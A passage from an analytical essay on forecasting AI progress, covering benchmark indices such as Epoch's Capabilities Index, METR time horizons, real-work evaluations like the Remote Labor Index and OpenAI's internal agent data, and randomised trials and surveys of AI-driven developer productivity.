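Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did try to allow for this by adjusting for models' release dates. Zhu tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that academic tests do not, using 96 model set-ups that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. A structural test found no separate economic factor, meaning a pattern of strengths shared by the four economic benchmarks but not by the other eight. In a predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from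 the other 11. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and a summary with three factors explained 81%.

The results conflict partly because the tests differ in how large an effect must be to be detected. With only 96 set-ups, a second factor has to be large to stand out from chance, while a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. The gain also depends on the prediction method. It reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the economic scores less well. The gain was about as large for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so one number leaves something out, but the missing part isn't necessarily economic skill. The 77% matters more for forecasting because it means a model's economic scores are mostly predictable from its other scores. A new record on an economic benchmark therefore adds less evidence than the benchmark's name suggests.

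### Combining benchmarks into an index

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach the maximum score. Saturation can happen faster. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, from The Decoder, reports 88% for a successor released the same year. Measuring a long trend therefore requires joining several benchmarks together.

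The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by giving each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which uses the same S-shaped function σ as METR's curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

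In an invented example where every α is 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so both its capability and the benchmark's difficulty can be set to 0. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2, and 27% on a hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4. The old and new models were not run on the same benchmark, but the middle model, which was run on both, links them. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

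Real scores never fit this exactly, so Ho and colleagues found the values that came closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster who had extended the line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. The published index now uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

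Combining benchmarks reduces independent errors. If each of 40 benchmarks scores a model about five points off in its own random direction, the average is off by only about 5/√40, or 0.8 points. But if all 40 scores are five points too high, so is the average, and adding 400 more benchmarks with the same bias would not help. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index inherits its benchmarks' limitations, including their lack of realism and probable tilt towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI adds that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and report only flattering scores. It counters the selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but those don't help if the developer trained the model for the tests.

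Like the errors in METR's task lengths, a shared bias changes the slope of a trend only if it varies. Zhu reports, for example, that removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination from a price index built on benchmark scores barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the index's growth by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. An index can therefore rank models reliably and still be misleading about the speed of progress.

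The shape of the trend also depends on the scale. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither scale has units that represent equal amounts of capability. Epoch's units depend on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve. The essay also points out that designers match the difficulty of new benchmarks to current models, so changes in benchmark design can look like changes in the pace of AI progress.

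Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up and found that the best models' capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of their threshold of a doubling. When they ran the test on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. METR's horizons seem to have accelerated at about the same time, but the essay suggests that both trends could share the same measurement artefact.

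### Two readings of high correlation

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, models have one general ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

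Developers also have an incentive to score well, and could be preparing their models for the tests themselves. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites an analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who interpreted the general factor in the scores as achievement, which is closer to accumulated learning than to the ability to handle new problems. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that LeCun said Meta's results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath before announcing a high score on it, and had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept that agreement.

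Release date, rather than either of these explanations, accounts for part of the correlation. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no change.

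High correlation is likely in both worlds, so a forecaster can't use it to tell which one we are in. The exceptions are more informative. In Epoch AI's data, a second, much smaller pattern sets apart Anthropic's Claude models, which are unusually good at using computers to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at everything else. Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later group contained just four models, so this drop is also weak evidence.

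In the deep world, a rising index is a reason to expect progress on work that models were neither trained nor tested on. In the contingent world, each new skill requires money and data, and broad progress lasts only as long as developers can pay for it. If developers are mainly preparing models for tests, scores can rise without much gain in useful skills. A forecaster could distinguish these cases by giving models an unusual task that was absent from their training and checking whether the index predicts the results. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the training data contained, and that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, so a collection of famous surprises would make the index look like a worse predictor than it is.

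## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

Most forecasts concern jobs, which involve a lot that no test includes. METR's test is fair and easy to repeat because its tasks are self-contained and marked automatically. But Lee points out that in a workplace, tasks depend on other tasks and people, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree about whether the finished work is good.

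METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. According to the list, none of the tasks involve cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are punishing, meaning that a mistake is hard to undo. A model that wrecks a practice database can start again, which a programmer who wrecks a customer's database often can't do. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, so results on tidy tasks probably overstate how well models would do at work.

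The human timings also differ from those in ordinary work, because METR timed newcomers. Someone who has maintained a program for years might take 20 minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer three hours. If a model can only just fix that fault, its horizon is three hours by METR's timings but 20 minutes for an employer who already has the maintainer.

### When people judge the result

Programmers write tests to check whether code works, but the people who maintain a project also want code they can read, test and build on. To measure the difference, METR (2025) took 18 requested changes from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR scored an AI agent's attempts by running the original programmer's tests and by having people review the code.

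The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but the reviewers found none of the 18 solutions they examined ready to use as it stood. The code typically lacked tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. With so small a sample, the true share of usable solutions could still be as high as 15%. The model is also nearly two years old.

Later models do better under review, but a large gap remains between their test scores and the share of their code that maintainers accept. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the hidden tests in SWE-bench, citing code quality and the projects' conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80% on the tests would produce acceptable code for about 40% of the tasks. Maintainers also reject some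 human-written code, so part of the gap is not specific to AI.

Maintainers reject some work that passes the tests. How much this should change a forecast depends on whether the rejected share is shrinking, which a single measurement can't show. If maintainers always reject half, acceptable work grows in proportion to the test score, and a forecaster can apply a fixed discount. If they reject less with each generation of models, acceptable work grows faster than the scores.

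Programs can't grade some kinds of work. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that call for judgement and matter to AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

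Yet the models' evaluation designs have improved. METR's graders placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", though a design can presumably clear the bar without being worth the time to build. The change is evidence of progress, but forecasters cannot extrapolate from two verbal grades as they can from a time horizon in hours, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, but acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to work whose results are hard to check.

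The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include product animations, architectural drawings, small video games and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each one for pay, taking a median of about 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. This figure predates all of the current models, so it is useful as a baseline for measuring progress but is a poor guide to what agents can do today.

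That baseline was far below what METR's results might have suggested. GPT-5, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's, it should have completed about 27% of 11.5-hour tasks. But many of the freelance projects are visual, and METR had found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Dividing GPT-5's horizon by 40 to 100 lowers the prediction to between 2% and 4%, close to the actual result. The match is rough and may be luck, but it suggests that much of the shortfall came from the kind of work involved, and that forecasters who apply a software horizon to "remote work" will again overestimate success rates.

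### Thousands of tasks from ordinary occupations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, tested a much wider range of work. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which excluded purely physical work. They then collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, producing more than 60,000 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits.

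Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The acceptance rate ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' acceptance rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

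Mertens and colleagues report ten fewer bad answers in a hundred, which sounds modest. They also calculate that the length of task models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's quickest estimate for software. Both descriptions are correct because the doubling time measures how quickly task length grows, not how quickly the success rate rises.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 60% success rate is odds of 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.41. A 70% rate is odds of 2.33, whose logarithm is 0.85. The best models therefore gained 0.44 log-odds in 15 months. Length, on the other hand, hardly affected success. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds by only 0.27. To bring a newer model back down from 70% to 60%, the task has to become longer by this factor:

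10^(0.44 / 0.27) ≈ 43

The models of late 2025 did about as well on 65-hour tasks as those of mid-2024 did on 1.5-hour tasks. This 43-fold increase in task length over 15 months is 5.4 doublings, or one every 2.8 months, which matches the published 2.7 apart from rounding.

This result depends as much on the 0.27 as on the improvement in the models. The table keeps the rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months and changes only how steeply success falls with length.

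| Log-odds lost when a task is ten times longer | Equivalent increase in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14, the flattest clear slope among the MIT study's job families | about 1,400-fold | 1.4 months |
| 0.27, the MIT study as a whole | 43-fold | 2.8 months |
| 0.39, the steepest slope among its job families | 14-fold | 4 months |
| 1.4, METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1-fold | 14 months |

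AI's success rate on a given task, which is what most users would notice, is improving more slowly for office work than for software, even though the doubling time is shorter for office tasks (2.7 months, compared with METR's figure of about four). METR's curve is steeper, so a 43-fold increase in horizon would raise success on a given task from 60% to about 93%. In the MIT data, the same increase went with a rise from 60% to 70%. Doubling times are therefore comparable only between tests with similar slopes. The change in success on tasks of a fixed length is more informative for comparing different kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues also measure this change, and find that the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

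A flat curve also makes the horizon almost meaningless. With 70% success on 1.5-hour tasks and a slope of 0.27, the best models of late 2025 would have a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, a full working year, and an 80% horizon of less than a minute. In roughly half of the job families, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success, so no useful horizon can be calculated for them.

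Part of the flatness is probably real. When errors compound, long tasks are hard because each step depends on earlier ones, and Mertens and colleagues show that their slope can measure how many such steps a task contains. A long report may take a person all day mostly because there is a lot to type, rather than because it has many dependent steps. But the task lengths are the evaluators' estimates, and random errors in them also flatten the curve. If the true slope were twice as steep, the same success rates would imply a doubling time twice as long, about 5.5 months.

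Newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. A forecaster who expects companies to make models bigger without improving them in other ways should therefore expect less progress on long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to project that models will complete 88 to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power could slow. Their data end in the third quarter of 2025, so the projection doesn't use any models released in 2026. The scorers were also imagining how a manager would react to a self-contained example. They didn't have to send the answer to a client or discover a month later that it was wrong. The study represents the range of occupations much better than METR's tasks do, but it represents the conditions in which people work no better.

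### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies can observe agents doing real work for their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

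Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They answered 72% of technical questions successfully, built 29% of the environments that staff wanted for training and testing models, and succeeded at 25% of tasks involving the software that runs finished models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the data. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

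In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, based on OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google published when it released Gemini Argon. He compares these with the 80% horizons that METR's chart would imply for the same companies' models, estimated from their scores on a capabilities index. Those are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100 and that the gap is widening.

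Naam is right that there is a gap, and OpenAI says that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the benchmark side of Naam's comparison is extrapolated using the rule of thumb that five index points double the 80% horizon. If the rule put a model ten points too high, the gap would shrink by a factor of four.

Real requests can also be impossible to fulfil because the researcher described the task badly or the agent's tools broke. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a curve like METR's for Opus 4.6, the horizon at 94% is a tenth of the horizon at 80%, so a fairly small share of bad requests would by itself make an agent look ten times less capable. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and he says the uncertainty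 in his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. But a figure this sensitive can't be precise, and he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the 16-minute and nine-minute figures may not be comparable.

Experts' speed advantage over newcomers could explain another large part of the gap. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's task lengths describe researchers who know the code well, and METR's describe newcomers, a tenfold correction would cut the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. This is the most favourable case for the benchmark, because ten is the top of the range and OpenAI's estimates may not all assume an expert. An employer choosing between the agent and an expert would still care about the uncorrected figures.

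Staff also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed as the agents improved. In an invented example, a team gives an agent 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones. It completes half of the routine tasks and a tenth of the hard ones, 42 in all. A better agent can do 70% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, so the team gives it 30 routine tasks and 70 hard ones. The measured success rate stays at 42%, although the agent improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of work.

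Selection can also inflate the observed success rate. Researchers presumably withhold tasks they expect an agent to fail, so those tasks never enter the data. The observed rate could therefore be higher than the rate on all the work at OpenAI, even while its growth understates how fast the agents are improving.

### How fast the real horizons are growing

Naam's claim about growth matters more to a forecast than the gap itself, because exponential growth would close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings. In OpenAI's figures, its agents scored 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% on tasks half as long in March. So at that level of success, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months.

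The same data lead to a different answer at higher success rates. The table shows each month's horizon at three success rates, calculated by treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8-hour and 5.7-hour tasks and fitting a line to their log-odds of success.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.8 months |
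| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks. The 80% row comes from extending the line far below the shortest tasks, so its closeness to Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly a coincidence. But the calculation shows how Naam can find slow growth where others see fast growth. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve, so the 50% horizon grew quickly while the 80% horizon barely changed.

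OpenAI's 80% horizon would take about eight years to grow 33-fold if it doubled every 19 months, and about two years if it doubled every five. Which rate is right depends on why the curve flattened. If agents can now do long tasks but still fail unpredictably on short ones, Naam's pessimism is justified, at least for work that needs high reliability. If staff have started to send agents vaguer and harder requests of every length, or if a fixed share of requests is impossible, the 80% horizon is a poor measure of progress and the 50% horizon is a better one. OpenAI could find out which explanation is correct by setting aside a few hundred real tasks and giving them to every new model.

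Even the 50% time horizon, a little over two hours in October, is well below METR's benchmark estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier. A forecast about work inside AI companies should therefore start from a much shorter horizon than the one on METR's chart. The evidence that it should also assume much slower growth is weaker.

### From ability to use

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart to support the view that AI is a normal technology. He writes that people who hold this view prefer market indicators, while those who expect AI to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Naam's evidence is unusual because it comes from the industry and still shows a large gap between test results and ordinary work.

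Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was weak evidence about legal practice, they point out, because lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. As it spreads, they think, more of people's work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

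Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that AI was already spreading faster than this account allows, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. A chatbot needs no new building, and it can explain how to use it. The *AI 2027* camp also argues that AI research could still accelerate rapidly if the wider economy adopted AI slowly, since only AI companies need to adopt it for that to happen.

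OpenAI's data show very fast adoption. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once. Alexander's reply would predict this, and one would most expect it at an AI company. But the agents failed at most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they received, so poor reliability held them back, not reluctant managers or old-fashioned workplaces. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmark scores overstate usefulness. It doesn't support a forecast of 50 years, because the success rate on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

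High success rates may also leave more work for people than they seem to. If models complete 90% of text-based tasks acceptably by 2030, which is within the MIT projection, a worker who delegates 20 independent tasks a week will get 20 acceptable results in only about one week in eight. In the other weeks somebody has to find the bad results, and if that takes nearly as long as doing the tasks, the employer saves little. Halving the failure rate to 5% would raise the share of weeks with no failures to 36%.

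## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds people up

A benchmark tests a model without the person who has to instruct it and check its work, so it can't show whether that person saves time. Testimonials come from people who use the model, but a programmer who reports working twice as fast with AI is guessing how long the work would have taken otherwise. To measure "uplift", the gain in speed or success that people get from using an AI, researchers need to know how the same people would have done without it.

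Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor substitute for a randomized trial, because people who take up a new tool may already be faster or have easier work. If researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI on, the two sets of tasks otherwise differ only by chance, which a confidence interval accounts for. The results can still be distorted if people use AI when they aren't supposed to, or if a company updates the model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and tools, not about AI in general.

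### Sixteen developers in early 2025

The best-known trial of this kind is METR's, which ran from February to June 2025 and is described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. Defining the tasks in advance avoids a problem with some earlier trials, which counted lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

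The developers completed 246 tasks. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

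The slowdown held up under several checks. The raw slowdown was 34%, partly because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using predictions that developers made before the coin flip. Timing the work from screen recordings gave almost the same result as using the developers' own records. The recordings also showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

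Nobody knows why the developers misjudged their own speed. Rush told IBM's magazine that the study doesn't fully address this (interview in Davison, *Does AI really make coding faster?*). One possibility is that people judge time partly by effort. Some developers said working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

### How far the result reached

The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down on code they knew very well. It also shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up, which matters for every survey that relies on people's own estimates.

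Many people generalized the result beyond the trial. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. Becker and colleagues had warned against such readings, writing that they had no evidence about most programmers, other kinds of work, or what tools would do in the near future. Within the trial, the slowdown seemed larger on tasks that developers knew best, so someone new to a project might well have benefited. Four of the 16 developers were faster with AI. One of them, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025).

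The trial also did not measure how capable AI was. METR's reviewers found that an agent's code can work and still lack tests and documentation. An expert who has to add them may save no time, even if models could do none of the task a year earlier. A forecaster could fairly use the trial's result as a warning against inferring workplace gains from benchmark scores.

Results for smaller groups within the trial were not robust. The only developer known at first to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eliminate the slowdown. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience, and including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

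### The follow-up

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were already quoting the first figure as an 18% productivity boost.

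The change between the trials is better supported than either new estimate. If the two results were independent, the change from 19% more time to 18% less would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces. But the comparison is between 16 developers and the ten of them who were willing to return.

The main problem was that more developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. After the first trial, one participant had already said they were unlikely to join another because of the ban on AI for half the tasks.

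This biases the measured speedup downward. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only seven tasks, and AI cuts their total from 14 hours to 13, or by 7%. The trial also understates the speedup if it loses the developers who gain most, or if developers abandon the slowest tasks after the coin flip forbids AI. One participant completed none of the tasks in the no-AI group.

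METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found that developers could partly predict this. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest, though TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it widened the difference. TFD raised its estimate of the overall saving from 6% to about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data.

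AI could speed up the missing tasks more than any task in the data. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. It is unclear which way other problems bias the results. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they struggled to say how long either took, and some produced work of different quality with AI than without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the data suggested "material acceleration". That may well be true, but it relies on METR's judgement about the missing data as much as on the measurements.

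### Faster is not the same as more valuable

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Both answers can be accurate, because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents, which take an hour each, and four hours making changes to a program, which take five hours each. AI then cuts each change to one hour, so the engineer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a change to four of each.

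- Today's output would have taken 24 hours without AI, a threefold speedup.
- The old output would now take 4.8 hours, a speedup of only 1.67.
- If the value of a day's work is √(documents × changes), it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

The gain in value lies between the other two if people divide their time sensibly. Someone who reports a speedup is probably thinking of today's tasks, which gives the highest of the three numbers. Those tasks can include jobs people do only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Estimates from records of AI use can overstate the gain in the same way. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate that a coding agent sped up seven of its staff by factors of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for, and treated this as a soft upper limit on their real gain.

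METR gave several reasons to doubt even the answers about value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Answers to two of the questions should have matched but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports polls of AI company staff with estimates of up to twelvefold, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

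Developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI made them 1.25 times as fast when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 by 1.5 roughly corrects for this and gives 0.9 to 1.3, a range that includes 1, or no speedup. But there is little reason to expect 349 people using agents in 2026 to be wrong by the same factor as 16 people using a code editor in 2025.

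As with time horizons, the trend would still hold if respondents' bias stayed constant. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, a rise of about 50%, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. However, they gave all three answers in one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare answers recorded at the time instead of relying on recall.

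### Old trials and new surveys

A trial takes months to run and longer to publish, and people keep citing it after the tools have changed. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cited the 19% slowdown in June 2026 without mentioning METR's February follow-up. Favourable results go out of date too. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reported in October that AI had raised the number of tasks completed by 26% in randomised trials with 4,867 developers. Becker and colleagues had listed those trials a year earlier as tests of AI weaker than GPT-4. Someone writing in late 2026 could thus cite proper trials showing a 26% gain or a 19% loss, but none of those trials tested the tools then in use.

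More recent evidence often consists of opinions. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), a company's study of a coding agent, sent six surveys to 500 participants and received 405 responses in total, or about 14% per survey. On average, 77% of respondents were frequent users, and people who had stopped using the tool may have had little reason to answer.

Companies' own records provide current measurements, but usually not from randomised trials. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that Microsoft engineers who adopted coding agents in January 2026 merged 24% more code changes over the next four months than the trend among non-adopters predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They found no effect when they applied the same method to a made-up start date in October 2025. This supports the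 result, but it can't rule out that people adopted the agents just as they began a busy project.

Merged changes may not be worth much either. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. The study found that requests to merge code rose by a very similar 23% after companies started using AI agents, but it found no significant change in how fast they completed tracked tasks. Reviewers had become the bottleneck, and the average request took 49% longer to merge.

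### A trial that could keep up

A controlled trial could compare this year's AI tools with last year's. Bowley doubts that anyone can still run a controlled experiment, since everyone now uses AI, but developers would presumably be much more willing to use last year's tools for half their tasks than to work without AI. Forecasters need comparisons between generations of tools to estimate a trend. If each new generation cut the time tasks take by 10% compared with the one before, three generations would cut it by 27%.

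*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used a similar design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who each got one of 13 models of different ages or no AI. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%. An earlier trial with 300 translators, reported under the same title (Merali, 2024), also found that newer and larger models helped more. The 8% is uncertain, partly because people could use only a chatbot. The analysis also treated those without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend may be the difference between some AI and none. Neither the 8% result, with a p-value of about 0.04, nor METR's 19% slowdown meets the 0.005 threshold that guidelines for such trials recommend for accepting a new causal claim.

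A trial of this design with programmers would keep the best feature of METR's first trial, in which developers described real tasks before the coin flip. Reviewers who don't know which tool produced the work could then score its quality. AI companies would have to keep old versions available. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners suggested this. If tasks varied as much as they did in 2025, an 80% chance of detecting an 8% improvement would require about 1,700 tasks. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, developers' pay would cost about half a million dollars. Detecting a 20% improvement with the same probability would require about 240 tasks, roughly as many as in the original trial.

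Large employers could run randomised trials more cheaply by using a lottery to decide which teams get a new tool first. They would need to randomise whole teams, because colleagues share code and habits. They would also need to count finished features instead of merged changes. Microsoft gave some divisions Claude Code before others. If it had chosen the order by lottery, its engineers' 24% gain would be much easier to interpret.

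## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

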